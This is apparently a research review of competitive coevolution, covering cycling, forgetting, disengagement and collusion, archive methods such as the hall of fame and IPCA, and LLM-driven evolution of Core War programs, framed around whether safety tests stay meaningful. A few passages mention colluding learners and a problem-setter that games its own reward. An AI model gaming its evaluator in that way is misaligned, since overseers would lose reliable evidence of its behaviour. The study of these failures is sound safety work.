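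In the first study, each player consisted of three probabilities, one each for playing rock, paper and scissors. Two populations of 20 evolved for 256 generations, and every player met all 20 opponents in games of ten bouts. The populations cycled regularly, which appeared as clear diagonal bands in the plot after some image processing. At generation 120, the best player in one population always chose paper. That population then turned to rock, moved on to scissors around generation 150, and was back to 91 per cent paper around generation 165.

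Occasional checks can easily miss the unsafe phase of a cycle that lasts about 45 generations. If rock were the unsafe move, checks at generations 120 and 165 would both find a player that almost always chooses paper. Irregular or more frequent checks would be more likely to catch the switch to rock.

In the second study, each player was a small machine with internal states. Its current state determined its move, and the opponent's move determined its next state. Mutations to such a machine tend to either leave its behaviour unchanged or change it drastically. The two populations, now of 25 players each, still cycled, but in uneven jumps, and the plot for this run showed a tartan pattern. The best player in population A came to favour paper eight times, and on two of those occasions the best player in population B had not favoured rock first. At generation 48, the populations were disengaged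 because everyone in A played scissors and everyone in B played rock. A mutation in A to either paper or rock would have helped.

The third study used the same machines and the same mutations but removed selection, so players reproduced at random, whatever their scores. The populations changed independently of each other and followed no repeating sequence, yet the plot was again tartan. Cartlidge and Bullock could tell the second and third studies apart only by tracking what the players did.

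They show one representative run from each study and compare the plots by eye, so a statistical measure might still separate the two kinds of tartan. They concede this but find it disappointing that a tool meant for visual inspection should need such a measure. Their game is also intransitive by design. The studies therefore establish that a tartan plot can come from either cycling or drift, but not how many of the ten published examples came from each.

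The difference between cycling and drifting matters to an operator who finds that a safety property has disappeared. If the run is cycling, selection may have removed the property because it was a disadvantage against the latest opponents, and bringing back earlier opponents could restore the pressure to keep it. If the run is drifting, the score is not distinguishing between candidates, and bringing back opponents that everyone beats or everyone loses to would change nothing. The plot cannot show which is happening, so the operator has to look at the behaviour itself.

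### Progress against whom

A plot of past contests has a further limit, because every opponent in it comes from the same run. Miconi (2007), in *The Road to Everywhere*, distinguishes three kinds of progress and attributes much of the confusion about coevolution to mixing them up. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a comparison of algorithms from Italy's National Research Council, defines them as follows:

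- local progress is improvement against current opponents;
- historical progress is improvement against opponents from earlier generations of the same run;
- global progress is improvement against all possible opponents.

The last step in the number game is only local progress. The newcomer, (1, 6), beats the current player, (4, 5), but would lose to an earlier player, (2, 4).

Nobody can play all possible opponents, so researchers estimate global progress with opponents from separate runs, which have different histories. To compare two training methods, an experimenter can run each several times and play the best candidates from one against the best opponents from the other. Opponents from later in the same run are weaker evidence. Miconi and Channon insist on separate runs because even a perfect record against a candidate's own predecessors may only reflect how little those predecessors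 varied.

Miconi and Channon recount experiments by Nolfi and Floreano with predator and prey robots. In one experiment, each generation faced only the champion of the opposing population's previous generation. In another, it also faced earlier champions. As intended, newer robots in the second experiment were significantly better at outperforming their own ancestors. But when the researchers matched robots from the two experiments, those trained against earlier champions sometimes lost to those trained without them. Miconi and Channon say only that this happened "in some circumstances", not how often.

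An example shows why this is possible. Suppose there are ten kinds of opponent, and the history of one run contains only four of them. A candidate that beats all four has a perfect historical record but might beat none of the other six. A candidate from another run, trained without any history, might beat two of those four and five of the other six. It would look forgetful by comparison, even though it beats seven of the ten kinds and the first candidate beats only four.

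A safety test passed earlier in a run raises questions about both historical and global progress. If the run has made historical progress, later candidates can still cope with dangers that the run has already produced. But people usually test a system before release to find out how it copes with dangers it has not yet met, and global progress is the relevant measure for that. Passing every past test cannot establish global progress, however many tests there are.

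### Keeping old opponents in an archive

The best-known remedy for forgetting is to test new candidates against earlier champions. Rosin and Belew proposed this in 1997 as the *hall of fame*. Training saves a copy of the best individual from each generation, and later candidates play against a random sample from this archive. An ability that beats an old opponent then continues to earn points after that opponent has died out. In the first number game, requiring each newcomer to beat every stored player would have stopped the cycle, because (4, 5) loses to (1, 6).

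A candidate tested against a sample from an archive does not have to beat every old opponent. Its fitness is its average result over the sample, so it can lose to one opponent and make up for it against others. Some archive methods have formal guarantees under stated conditions, but *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* notes that the hall of fame does not guarantee global progress. The hope is that a candidate forced to beat more and more old opponents will find strategies that also work on new ones.

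That study compares the hall of fame with three alternatives, using predator and prey robots with neural-network controllers. All four methods use the same evolutionary procedure. Each generation, it creates 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, scores each copy in ten contests against different opponents, and moves the parent in the direction that the scores favour. Each experiment runs for 75 billion simulation steps. The methods differ mainly in how they choose the opponents.

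| Method | Opponents used for scoring | What happens to old opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Archive (hall of fame) | 10 drawn at random from every stored champion | All stay for the whole run |
| Maxsolve* | 10 drawn at random from an archive of at most 25,000 | Consistently weaker ones drop out when the archive is full |
| Archive* | 10 drawn at random from one archive that ten populations share | All stay for the whole run |
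| Generalist | 10 strong opponents from a current population of 80 | They disappear once better ones replace them |

The Generalist method has no archive. It copies ten parents and trains the copies for 20 generations against ten opponents, chosen because they do well against those parents. It then tests the trained copies against all 80 current opponents, 70 of which were not used in training. A trained copy replaces one of the worst parents only if it does better than that parent on this wider test. This discards changes that helped against the ten training opponents but hurt against the others.

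According to the study's abstract, all four methods lead to global progress in the long term, but they differ in speed and in how often they regress. The Generalist method did best. The abstract also describes it as the only method capable of producing global progress "during evolution", which is hard to reconcile with the first claim unless it means progress that continues throughout the run. On that reading, the other three methods would regress along the way but still end up ahead of where they started.

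The Generalist method ranked first, and it is the only method that does not store old opponents. This suggests that testing each change against opponents outside the training sample can improve general ability more than keeping a long history of opponents does. However, the evidence comes from one predator-prey task, and the Generalist method also maintains 80 parents, while the hall of fame has one on each side. Part of the Generalist method's advantage may come from its larger and more varied population.

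A safety engineer might rank the methods differently. The Generalist method keeps no copy of opponents that have died out, so it can forget how to beat them. Its average result against all possible opponents could improve even as it loses protection against a particular one. All four methods were reported to make global progress eventually, but temporary losses could still occur along the way, and an operator who installed a candidate during one would be using a system with that weakness.

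A drawback of the archives is dilution. With 25,000 stored opponents and ten drawn in each generation, each opponent is drawn about once in 2,500 generations. A class of opponents that made up 1 per cent of the archive would be absent from about nine generations in ten. A safety test that was simply added to the archive would therefore have almost no influence. Maxsolve* might even delete it, because the method judges a stored opponent by its average results against candidates from ten phases of the run. An opponent that exposes one rare but serious flaw could have a poor average in every phase.

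Randomly generated opponents do not depend on the run's own history. The study explains that they are not a full substitute because they never get stronger, so a learner that trains only against them does not learn to beat strong opponents. Earlier work by Samothrakis and colleagues found that this approach performed much worse than a version of Maxsolve.

### Programs that fight all their predecessors

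In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) tried the archive idea on computer programs, using a language model to generate the mutations. The programs, called warriors, compete in Core War, a programming game from 1984. They share one circular memory, typically of 8,000 cells, and take turns executing instructions. Instructions and data are not kept separate in memory, so a warrior can overwrite an opponent's code and crash it. The last warrior running wins. The game runs inside a simulator, so it is a relatively safe place to evolve programs that attack one another.

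The procedure starts with one warrior, w₀. In round t, evolution searches for a new warrior that does as well as possible in a simulation with all its predecessors,

wₜ = the warrior w with the highest expected fitness against {w₀, …, wₜ₋₁}.

To keep a varied collection of warriors within each round, the search groups them by how many processes they start and how much of the memory they use, and keeps the best in each group. The language model receives a short manual for the programming language and instructions to write a new warrior or improve an existing one. Each round's champion stays in the archive unchanged. The model does not learn during the run, so the experiment does not address whether language models cycle when trained by self-play.

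Kumar and colleagues used 294 warriors written by people as an outside benchmark. They first ran single rounds, in which each new warrior had only one opponent to beat. This training produced specialists. As a group, the new warriors defeated or matched 283 of the 294, or 96 per cent, but any single one defeated only about 28 per cent. The first figure includes draws, but the gap is too large for that to matter much.

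The warriors became increasingly general, as measured against human-written warriors, as they went through more rounds and so faced more predecessors. Because the human-written warriors came from outside the run, this is evidence of global progress and not just historical progress. It is the most encouraging result for archives in this section, whereas the archive-trained robots sometimes lost to their rivals.

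Comparing one round with many does not isolate the benefit of a moving evaluator, however, because later warriors faced more opponents as well as opponents that had evolved in response to one another. A fixed panel of 20 good warriors, in place from the first round, might have produced the same generality. Each contest is also a free-for-all in which opponents can eliminate one another, so a warrior may score well without being able to beat every predecessor in a duel. An old weakness could remain hidden as long as some other program usually crashes the opponent that would exploit it.

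As the archive grows, the newest predecessor makes up a smaller share of the opposition, from half in round 2 to a twentieth in round 20. Kumar and colleagues point out that the fitness function therefore changes less with each round. A threshold calibrated late in such a run should stay accurate for longer than one calibrated early, which partly answers the objection to score limits under a changing evaluator. But a new and dangerous kind of opponent that appears late has very little effect on the score, so a candidate could be helpless against it and still do well.

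Warriors from separate runs also behaved more alike as the rounds progressed. Kumar and colleagues compare this to the separate evolution of eyes in insects and mammals, and take it as a sign of pressure towards one general-purpose strategy. Testing warriors against opponents from another run is a common check on global progress, but it is a less independent test if all runs tend towards the same behaviour. Matches between evolved warriors would not reveal a weakness they all share, which is why the human-written warriors are valuable as opponents.

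Better general performance would make a warrior more dangerous outside its simulator, because a warrior is an attack program and a generalist works against more unfamiliar opponents than a specialist does. Kumar and colleagues mention real cybersecurity exploits and defences as a possible application of the method. In that setting, an early test showing that an evolved program could attack only one kind of target would become less reliable with each successful round of training.

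## Controlled experiments on disengagement and collusion

Disengagement stops selection, unlike cycling, in which some candidates still score higher than others in every round. In the simplest of Watson and Pollack's number games, each player is a single number, and the larger number wins. If one population holds numbers from 90 to 95 and the other holds numbers from 10 to 15, every member of the first scores 1 and every member of the second scores 0, so a 95 has no better chance of reproducing than a 90.

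Random reproduction does the most damage when mutation lowers numbers more often than it raises them, which is likely for any candidate that is already good. The first population then falls from the nineties into the eighties and seventies, but it keeps scoring 1 until its worst members fall to the level of the best members of the other population.

### Decline at a constant score

Cartlidge produced this decline in experiments that he partly published with Bullock. Each player was a string of 100 bits, and its number was the count of ones. The 25 hosts and 25 parasites started with all zeros. Every player met five random opponents per generation, and each bit had a 3 per cent chance of mutating. A mutated host bit became 1 or 0 with equal probability, while a mutated parasite bit became 1 with probability 0.75 in some runs and 0.9 in others. This bias represents the unequal difficulty of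 many real contests. Evading a pursuer, for example, is often easier at first than catching an evader.

In a typical run with a bias of 0.75, both populations climbed until the system neared the maximum, between generations 100 and 150. They disengaged for about 25 generations, recovered, and disengaged again from generation 250 to 500. During the second disengagement, the hosts drifted to about 50 ones and the parasites to about 75, the averages that mutation alone would produce. With a bias of 0.9, the populations disengaged within 50 generations and did not re-engage.

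Under the mutation rule, the offspring of a disengaged parasite with p ones have, on average, p + 0.03 × (75 − p) ones. A population averaging 95 ones loses 0.6 in the first generation, reaches 85 after about 23 generations and falls below 80 after about 46. If safe operation required at least 80 ones, the average parasite would stop meeting that requirement while its score stayed at 1.

In a later run in *Substitution of the Fittest*, the parasites improved after the populations disengaged. Both populations had about 50 ones at that point, and mutation was biased towards ones in the parasites and towards zeros in the hosts. The parasites then drifted up to 75 ones while the hosts fell to 25. The parasites scored 1 throughout, as did the declining parasites in Cartlidge's run, so a perfect score does not show whether a population is getting better or worse.

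Selection can also cause disengagement. When parasites win most contests, only the few that some hosts can beat distinguish good hosts from bad. Those parasites score slightly lower than the unbeaten ones, so they leave fewer offspring. The next generation contains more parasites that beat every host, and the hosts' scores become more alike.

Real success can also cause disengagement. Once every sorting network in a population sorts every list, all the lists score 0 and begin to drift. Cartlidge expects drifting lists to become easier to sort, which would let networks lose some of their ability without failing a test. Even if an engineer correctly verified that the networks were perfect at that point, their perfect scores would be weaker evidence of their ability with each later generation.

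Cartlidge also ran the number game with random parasites that inherited nothing from earlier generations. Most were too strong or too weak to distinguish between hosts, but usually a few could. The hosts settled at about 60 ones, compared with 50 under mutation alone. Hosts that stayed engaged with coevolving parasites scored about 30 points higher than those tested against random ones, while hosts whose coevolving parasites had disengaged scored lower than those tested against random ones.

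### Rewarding tests that can be beaten

Cartlidge and Bullock's remedy, *reduced virulence*, gives the highest reward to parasites that win often but not always. The name comes from biology, where a parasite that kills its host too quickly may not spread. The method first divides each parasite's score by the best parasite score of that generation, which gives a relative score x between 0 and 1. Selection then uses

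f(x, v) = 2x/v − x²/v²,

where v is a setting between 0.5 and 1. The formula can also be written as 1 − (1 − x/v)², so the reward is highest, at 1, when x equals v. With v = 0.75, a parasite that wins as often as the best one has x = 1 and receives 2/0.75 − 1/0.5625 = 2.67 − 1.78 = 0.89. A parasite that wins half as often receives 0.89 too.

| Relative score x | Reward at v = 1 | Reward at v = 0.75 | Reward at v = 0.5 |
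|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 0.75 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

The target win rate is the best parasite's win rate multiplied by v. If the best parasite wins 80 per cent of its contests, v = 0.75 favours parasites that win 60 per cent of theirs.

In typical runs of the number game, setting v to 0.75 from the start kept the populations engaged throughout, even with a mutation bias of 0.9. When Cartlidge instead started runs in a disengaged state, 30 for each value of v, the time until the populations re-engaged did not depend on v. This is because when every parasite beats every host, every parasite has x = 1, and the formula gives them all the same reward whatever v is.

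The method's weaker opposition kept selection going but also lowered the standard that the players reached. To measure this effect, Cartlidge let a single population play against itself, which kept it engaged, and compared the average number of ones after 600 generations. The average was 99.1 at v = 1, 94.8 at v = 0.75 and 75.1 at v = 0.5.

The results appeared to carry over to sorting networks for 13 items. Cartlidge measured the networks' quality objectively by checking them against every possible input. Lower virulence gave significantly better networks, especially in small populations. When hosts and parasites met at random, ordinary coevolution did not clearly beat random test lists until the populations reached 100. Cartlidge calls these results suggestive but not conclusive, because the problem is too complex to show exactly why one setting did better.

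The remedy creates a problem for safety testing. Suppose one evolving test exposes a dangerous flaw that every current candidate has. Every candidate fails the test, so it wins all its contests and, at v = 0.5, receives no reward. Selection would then tend to remove the test that a safety engineer most needs. A single population of tests may not be able to both keep learning going and block unsafe releases.

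Disengagement is fairly easy to detect. Cartlidge measures engagement by counting how many of the possible scores occur in a population. If each candidate plays five opponents and can win, draw or lose each contest, there are 11 possible scores. If eight of them occur, engagement is (8 − 1)/(11 − 1) = 0.7, and if every candidate has the same score, it is 0. He used this number to adjust v during a run, which brought the average in the self-playing population back up to about 99 ones. An operator could also use it as an alarm, though it would be less reliable in noisy contests, because luck can give candidates different scores even when there is no systematic difference for selection to act on.

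### Holding back the leading population

*Substitution of the Fittest* intervenes in both populations. It calculates the average score of each and takes the difference, δ, as the level of disengagement. When δ rises from one generation to the next, the method replaces

κ = n · δ^(1/δ)

individuals in each population of size n, rounded up. For n = 25 and δ = 0.5, this is 25 × 0.5² = 6.25, so seven. In the trailing population, copies of the seven best replace the seven worst. In the leading population, copies of the seven worst replace the seven best. The method then raises the scores of the trailing side by δ and lowers those of the leading side by δ before selection.

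The experimenters compared substitution with a version of reduced virulence that adjusts v automatically. They ran the number game for 1,000 generations under 50 combinations of mutation bias, with 50 trials of each. Substitution kept the populations engaged in all 50 trials for 38 of the combinations, compared with 12 for automatic virulence. The comparison somewhat favours substitution, because the designers of automatic virulence had calibrated it for a narrower range of biases and for runs of 750 generations. In some cases, automatic virulence lost engagement only after the hosts had reached the maximum.

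Better engagement did not produce better players. With substitution, hosts reached the maximum in at least 40 of 50 trials under 20 combinations, compared with 21 combinations for automatic virulence. When the biases were very unequal, automatic virulence brought the hosts closer to the maximum. Substitution also wiped out whole lines of exceptional parasites at once, which the experimenters consider a possible weakness on more realistic problems. They tested substitution only on this game. Like reduced virulence, it cannot restart a fully disengaged system, because at δ = 1 the formula gives κ = n and the populations do not change.

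### Learning as a game between teacher and student

Scores cluster at the extremes under disengagement, but they can look normal under collusion. *Co-Evolution in the Successful Learning of Backgammon Strategy* (Pollack and Blair, 1998) analyses collusion with a model called the *meta-game of learning*, a name that distinguishes it from the game the learner is trying to master. In the model, a teacher T asks a student S a series of questions, and the student responds. In backgammon, the questions and responses are positions, dice rolls and moves. The teacher is rewarded for exposing and correcting the student's weaknesses, while the student is rewarded for avoiding correction. Each can change itself, within limits, to increase its own payoff.

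A separate environment E measures how well the student really performs, so E corresponds to objective fitness and the payoffs to subjective fitness. Pollack and Blair ask which payoffs for the student and teacher would make the student keep improving as measured by E. Collusion and disengagement lie at opposite ends of one scale, which is how closely the two payoffs are aligned. Collusion occurs when they are so closely aligned that the teacher gains by asking easy questions. If the payoffs are directly opposed, the questions may be so hard that the student fails them all and learns nothing, which is disengagement.

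Ficici and Pollack's *Challenges in Coevolutionary Learning* (1998) proposes a payoff between these extremes. In Cartlidge's account, each test faces a "friendly" and a "hostile" population of learners, and earns reward for being easy for the friendly one and hard for the hostile one. When the learners are sorting networks, the ideal test is a list that the friendly networks can sort and the hostile networks cannot. A list that every network can sort earns no reward from the hostile population, and a list that no network can sort earns none from the friendly population. Cartlidge objects that the method is complicated, needs a third population, and assumes that a test can be easy and hard at once.

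Pollack and Blair consider a simpler arrangement, in which students teach one another or a single student teaches itself. The questions then stay at about the right level, but the process can settle into a mediocre stable state, which they model as a Nash equilibrium, where no participant gains by changing only its own behaviour. They mention three kinds of behaviour that can lead to such an equilibrium but do not write out the payoffs, so the details below are constructed for this report.

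Self-play in chess can get stuck in repeated draws. Suppose training replaces a champion only if a challenger beats it. A champion that always steers towards a safe draw is never replaced, whereas one that takes risks to win will sometimes lose. A challenger that leaves the drawing line enters positions it has not practised, where it is more likely to lose than to win. Both could play far better chess, but no single small change improves either player's results.

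Blair and Pollack's *What makes a good co-evolutionary learning environment?* describes how play can become narrow. It divides the positions of a game into two regions, X and Y, which might be two styles of play. One trait steers games into X, and another improves play in X, possibly at the expense of Y. Each trait makes the other more valuable. If all games go to X, skill in Y has no benefit, and a player who is good only at X loses games by steering into Y. To benefit, a player would have to acquire skill in Y and start steering games there at the same time.

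A second population can break this loop or become part of it. If only population A can steer, its preference for X favors members of B that are good at X, so A gains less from X. If both can steer, each population's skill in X favors steering toward X, and the loop continues with both populations.

Players can collude by alternating easy wins. In Cartlidge's illustration, every chess player deliberately loses when playing Black, so everyone wins half of their games. A player that started to play properly as Black could win with both colours, so this is not yet an equilibrium. It becomes one if players stop giving games away to opponents that do not do the same, and if honest play scores less than taking turns. Football scoring, with three points for a win and one for a draw, meets the second condition. Two evenly matched players who always draw average 1 point per game, while two who take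 turns losing average 1.5. A player that accepts its win and then draws the next game gets 4 points from the two games instead of 3. From then on it gets 1 point per game instead of 1.5, so it loses the extra point over the next two games.

If a draw were worth exactly half a win, the player would keep that advantage and the arrangement would be unstable. Pollack and Blair also note that suitable self-play provably reaches optimal play in zero-sum games, where one side's gain is the other's loss. A learner can still get stuck in the drawing and narrowing cases in such games, because these cases need to be stable only against the small changes tested during training.

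Collusion does not require intention. A trait that steers games into X spreads when the players that carry it score well, just as a longer neck spreads among giraffes. A search for messages or plans among the participants could therefore find nothing even in a thoroughly collusive system. Blair and Pollack call the competing influences performer, infiltrator and evaluator, and say that they are anthropomorphising.

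People can end up in the same position, as in Pollack and Blair's example of a student who answers every question correctly and gives the teacher a good evaluation for not asking harder ones. The student's marks are perfect and neither person has a reason to change, but the student might still do badly on an outside exam. A problem-setter that games its own reward, or an attacker that stops attacking, would fit the same pattern.

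### A balanced score in a coin-tossing game

Equal scores can mislead, although they suggest well-matched opponents. Cartlidge shows this with two populations, one that generates coin tosses and one that predicts them. The desired predictor guesses heads and tails equally often and is right half the time. A population in which half the predictors always guess heads and the other half always guess tails is also right half the time. If the generators changed to all tails, the desired predictor would still score 50 per cent, but a predictor that always guesses heads would score zero.

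Cartlidge built a more elaborate version to see whether such a split would evolve. There were 50 hosts and 50 parasites, each a string of 100 Hs and Ts. A parasite with more Hs was more likely to toss heads. The host had to match the parasite's Hs if the toss was heads and its Ts if the toss was tails, and it needed at least 30 matches to win. The parasites that were hardest to match had about equal numbers of Hs and Ts.

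He varied virulence and *resource sharing*, a common way of keeping a population diverse. Under resource sharing, all the hosts that beat a given parasite split one point, so a host gains more from beating a parasite that few others can beat.

| | Without resource sharing | With resource sharing |
|---|---|---|
| v = 1 | Hosts cycle between matching Hs and matching Ts | Hosts split permanently into H specialists and T specialists |
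| v = 0.5 | Hosts become generalists | Hosts split at first, then become generalists |

The permanent split is a mediocre stable state. Hosts and parasites each won about half of the contests. A parasite that leaned towards heads or tails would have lost more often to the H or T specialists respectively, so the parasites stayed balanced. Each host was extremely vulnerable whenever the toss went the other way, so installing any one of them would have been a mistake. An engineer who waited for the scores to settle would have missed this, because the scores showed two evenly matched populations in a steady state.

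Resource sharing stopped the cycling but produced the collusion. Reduced virulence, which was meant to prevent disengagement, prevented both cycling and collusion in this game. Cartlidge knew of no technique designed specifically against mediocre stability. The table describes typical runs in a game he constructed to have these attractions, so it shows that the outcomes are possible but not how common they are elsewhere.

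### The backgammon hill-climber

Pollack and Blair developed the meta-game to explain why self-play had worked for Gerald Tesauro's TD-Gammon when it had usually led to brittle strategies in other games. To test whether Tesauro's learning algorithm was responsible, they replaced it with about the simplest method available.

Their player was a neural network with 3,980 adjustable numbers, called weights, all set to zero at the start. The network rated the position after each legal move, and the player chose the move with the highest rating. In each generation, the program created a challenger by adding random noise to the champion's weights. If the challenger won more than half of a few games against the champion, it replaced the champion. This method is hill-climbing, which keeps each change that appears to be an improvement.

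The first networks improved quickly and then became mediocre because of luck rather than collusion. It may take hundreds of games to show which of two similar backgammon players is better, so a lucky beginner could replace a well-tested champion. Pollack and Blair made three changes. They played games in pairs, with the same dice rolls and the sides reversed. They required the challenger to win three games out of four. Instead of replacing the champion, they moved its weights 5 per cent of the way towards the challenger's.

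Pollack and Blair used PUBEVAL as an outside measure. It is a moderately good public program that Tesauro had trained on the preferences of human experts. The champion's share of wins against PUBEVAL rose from 0 to about 33 per cent in 20,000 generations and then began to falter. Meanwhile, challengers beat the champion more and more often, so the system seemed to be improving faster than ever by the internal measure even as it got worse by the outside one. Pollack and Blair suspect that replacing the champion frequently, on the evidence of so few games, let the weights drift.

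They therefore made the test stricter, requiring five wins out of six after 10,000 generations and seven out of eight after 70,000. If the games were independent, an equally good challenger would pass the original test 31 per cent of the time, the second 11 per cent and the third 3.5 per cent. The paired dice change these figures, but such a challenger is still less likely to pass the stricter tests. After 100,000 generations, the network won 40 per cent of its games against PUBEVAL, and their best evolved networks won about 45 per cent.

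The first attempt to repeat the result mostly failed. Only one of ten new runs with the same settings produced a competitive player, so an engineer who copied the published settings from one good run would probably have got a bad player. In the other nine runs, the test seemed to have become strict too early, before challengers were winning often enough. Pollack and Blair then changed the rule so that the test became stricter only when more than 15 per cent of challengers had succeeded over 1,000 generations. All ten runs under the new rule produced competitive players, though none quite matched the original.

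Another experiment compared moving and fixed opponents. The champion and its challenger both played a third network, and the champion's weights changed only if it lost every game and the challenger won every game. Learning was fast at first and then slowed when the third network was a fixed one from generation 1,000, but was slow at first and sped up later when it was from generation 100,000. Using the current champion as the third network gave better results against PUBEVAL than any of the three fixed opponents tested. Each learning curve averages only four runs, but the results support the argument for moving evaluators, because the current champion was always an opponent at the right level.

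### Why backgammon may resist collusion

Pollack and Blair looked to backgammon itself to explain why a crude method had succeeded there when more careful ones had failed in other games. Draws are impossible, which rules out the first kind of collusion. Almost any position can lead to any other, and the dice push games into situations that neither player chose, so it is hard to keep play within a narrow range of positions. Deliberately bad early moves do not reliably give the opponent an easy win, because later rolls can reverse the advantage.

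They measured this last property by letting the final network play itself. They collected 100 positions from each stage of the game and estimated the chance of winning from each position by playing it out with 200 sequences of dice rolls. As long as the two sides' pieces could still block or hit each other, the chance typically stayed between 15 and 85 per cent, so almost every move affected a result that was still open. Dice alone do not keep a result open. Monopoly also uses them, but an early lead in property tends to grow.

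Blair and Pollack add two features from Karl Sims's simulation, in which creatures compete for a cube. The space is continuous, so a creature skilled on the left side of the arena can extend its skill to the right in small steps, with no barrier where a narrow style could become fixed. Creatures can also improve in many independent ways, such as by evolving a longer arm or a better sensor.

The explanation is plausible, but both papers present it as a hypothesis. Pollack and Blair did not test it by changing one feature at a time, for example by allowing draws in backgammon and checking whether collusion appeared. They also estimated the chances of reversal from games played by their own network, and they concede that stronger players might produce fewer reversals, which could weaken some of the protection against collusion.

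## Mathematical results on progress and stable solutions

Sevan Ficici argued in his 2004 doctoral thesis, *Solution Concepts in Coevolutionary Algorithms*, that failures such as cycling, forgetting and collusion share one cause, although most of the experimenters above treated them with separate remedies. A *solution concept* is a formal statement of which candidates, or sets of candidates, count as solutions. The fitness function supplies it in an ordinary search, but designers often leave it unstated in coevolution, and the rules for scoring and selection then favour some kind of solution that nobody chose. *Co-optimization* (Service, 2008) reports the suggestion that cycling and the other familiar failures arise when an algorithm does not correctly implement the solution concept its designer wanted.

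On this view, a run that looks like a failure may have successfully optimized for the wrong objective. This explains cycling and forgetting better than it explains disengagement, because an engineer can know exactly what counts as a correct sorting network and still get scores that do not distinguish one network from another.

### Three solution concepts and one payoff table

Under *maximum expected utility*, the solution is the candidate with the highest average result over all tests. Service describes this as one of the most common concepts in the coevolution literature.

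The *Pareto-optimal set* contains every candidate that no other candidate dominates when each test counts as a separate goal. One candidate dominates another if it does at least as well on every test and better on at least one.

In a *Nash equilibrium*, neither side gains by changing alone, and each may choose at random among several options with fixed probabilities.

A constructed example shows how much the choice of concept matters. Four driving programs take two tests, and the test-setter gains whatever a program loses.

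| Program | Test 1 | Test 2 | Average | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | 9 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| L | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| M | 0 | 8 | 4 | 0 |
| N | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Maximum expected utility selects K. The Pareto-optimal set is K, L and M, because only N does worse than another program (L) on both tests. The Nash equilibrium uses K and M half the time each, which averages 4.5 on either test. The test-setter uses Test 1 with probability 7/16 and Test 2 with probability 9/16. Against this mix, K and M both average 4.5, L averages 4 and N averages 3, so switching programs can't raise the average score.

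Suppose that a score below 3 on either test means a crash. Only L and N are fit for the road, but K has the highest average, and the equilibrium alternates between two programs that crash. The Pareto-optimal set includes L but gives no reason to prefer it. A fourth concept, *maximin*, selects the candidate whose lowest score is highest, which here is L. A better search algorithm would not help an engineer who had chosen one of the other concepts, because these results are already correct under those concepts.

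### Reports that never get worse

Even a well-chosen solution concept can give unstable answers while a search is still discovering new tests. In *Monotonic solution concepts in coevolution*, Ficici (2005) imagines an algorithm that remembers every behaviour it has found and periodically reports the best solution so far. He shows that whether the quality of these reports always improves depends on the solution concept. The concept behind the conventional coevolutionary algorithm does not guarantee that it will.

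The average can cause this problem with only two candidates, U and V. Suppose U passes tests 1, 4 and 5, V passes tests 2 and 3, and the search finds the tests in numerical order.

| Tests found | Passed by U | Passed by V | Highest average | Pareto-optimal set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | U | U |
| 1 to 3 | 1 | 2 | V | U and V |
| 1 to 5 | 3 | 2 | U | U and V |

The search keeps everything it has found, but its reported solution still changes from U to V and back to U. If test 1 were a safety test, the reported solution would pass it, then fail it, then pass it again. Perfect memory does not prevent cycling when the solution concept allows it. Service draws the same conclusion from Ficici's work, that some familiar failures are to be expected under a solution concept that is not monotonic, even if the algorithm implements it correctly.

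Researchers have built archives with formal guarantees for all three concepts. *A comparison of evaluation methods in coevolution* lists MaxSolve for maximum expected utility, the Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive (IPCA) for the Pareto-optimal set, and the Nash Memory for Nash equilibria. The hall of fame, which samples old champions, has no such guarantee.

The entry for MaxSolve is compatible with the example of U and V if progress means the number of known tests that the best candidate passes. In the table, that number goes from 1 to 2 to 3. It can never fall as long as the archive keeps every test and the candidate that passes the most, because adding a test or candidate cannot lower the highest count. But this guarantee covers only the number of tests passed, so a new best candidate may fail a test that the previous one passed.

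### How the archives work

IPCA protects particular tests from deletion. De Jong's *The Incremental Pareto-Coevolution Archive* starts by showing how an ability can disappear when an archive deletes tests. Suppose a stored learner passes test A but not test B, and the archive drops A. A new learner that passes B but not A then does better on the remaining test, so it replaces the old learner, and the ability to pass A is lost.

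An archive could keep several layers of runners-up, together with the tests that separate them, but De Jong sketches a proof that no fixed number of layers is enough. If each learner in a series passes every test its predecessor passes and one more, every stored learner eventually passes the oldest test. That test then no longer separates any of them, so the archive drops it. Later learners do not need to pass it, and they gradually replace all the learners that did. Safety tests are especially vulnerable to being dropped this way because every candidate is meant to pass them.

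IPCA avoids the problem with three rules:

- A test enters if the archive needs it to recognise the merit of a new learner, and it never leaves.
- A learner enters unless a stored learner dominates it or has exactly the same results.
- A learner leaves only when another learner dominates it.

The proof starts from the fact that when a learner leaves the archive, its replacement does at least as well on every stored test. So if a single learner could pass a set of tests before the replacement, a single learner still can afterwards. A new learner enters only if it passes some set of tests that no single learner in the previous archive could pass. The collection of test sets that a single learner in the archive can pass therefore grows and never shrinks.

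This guarantee is close to what a safety engineer would want from an earlier test result, but it has two restrictions. An operator would have to add the safety tests by hand, because a test that every learner passes doesn't help show a new learner's merit and may never enter the archive. The guarantee also applies to the archive as a whole rather than to each learner, so the archive could keep one learner that passes all the safety tests and another that passes all the performance tests without ever containing one that passes both sets.

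De Jong tried IPCA on a game where each learner and each test is a list of three numbers. Only the position of the test's highest number counts, and a learner passes if its number there is at least as high. The game rounded all numbers down to a multiple of 0.25, which hid most small improvements. Mutation added a random amount between −0.15 and 0.1, so mutations made candidates worse on average.

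Over 10,000 generations and 50 runs, IPCA steadily raised the lowest of the learner's three numbers. The same search without the archive got worse, and so did a standard competitive algorithm. The learner archive stayed small, but the test archive kept growing. A later variant that deletes old tests made sustained progress on the same game with small archives, but it lacks the guarantee.

Requiring each new candidate to beat every stored opponent also prevents regress, but it can halt the search. In the driving example, no program has the top score on both tests, so a search that required this would never accept any program. De Jong makes this objection to an earlier algorithm by Rosin and to the dominance tournament.

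The Nash Memory stores two sets of strategies: N, which holds the current approximation to the equilibrium, and M, which holds strategies not currently in it. For example, if a search in rock, paper, scissors has found only rock and paper, the equilibrium is to play paper every time, so N contains paper and M contains rock. When the search finds scissors, the equilibrium gives each of the three a probability of one third, and rock moves from M back into N. If the memory had discarded rock to save space, the new equilibrium would have been scissors alone, and the cycle would have continued.

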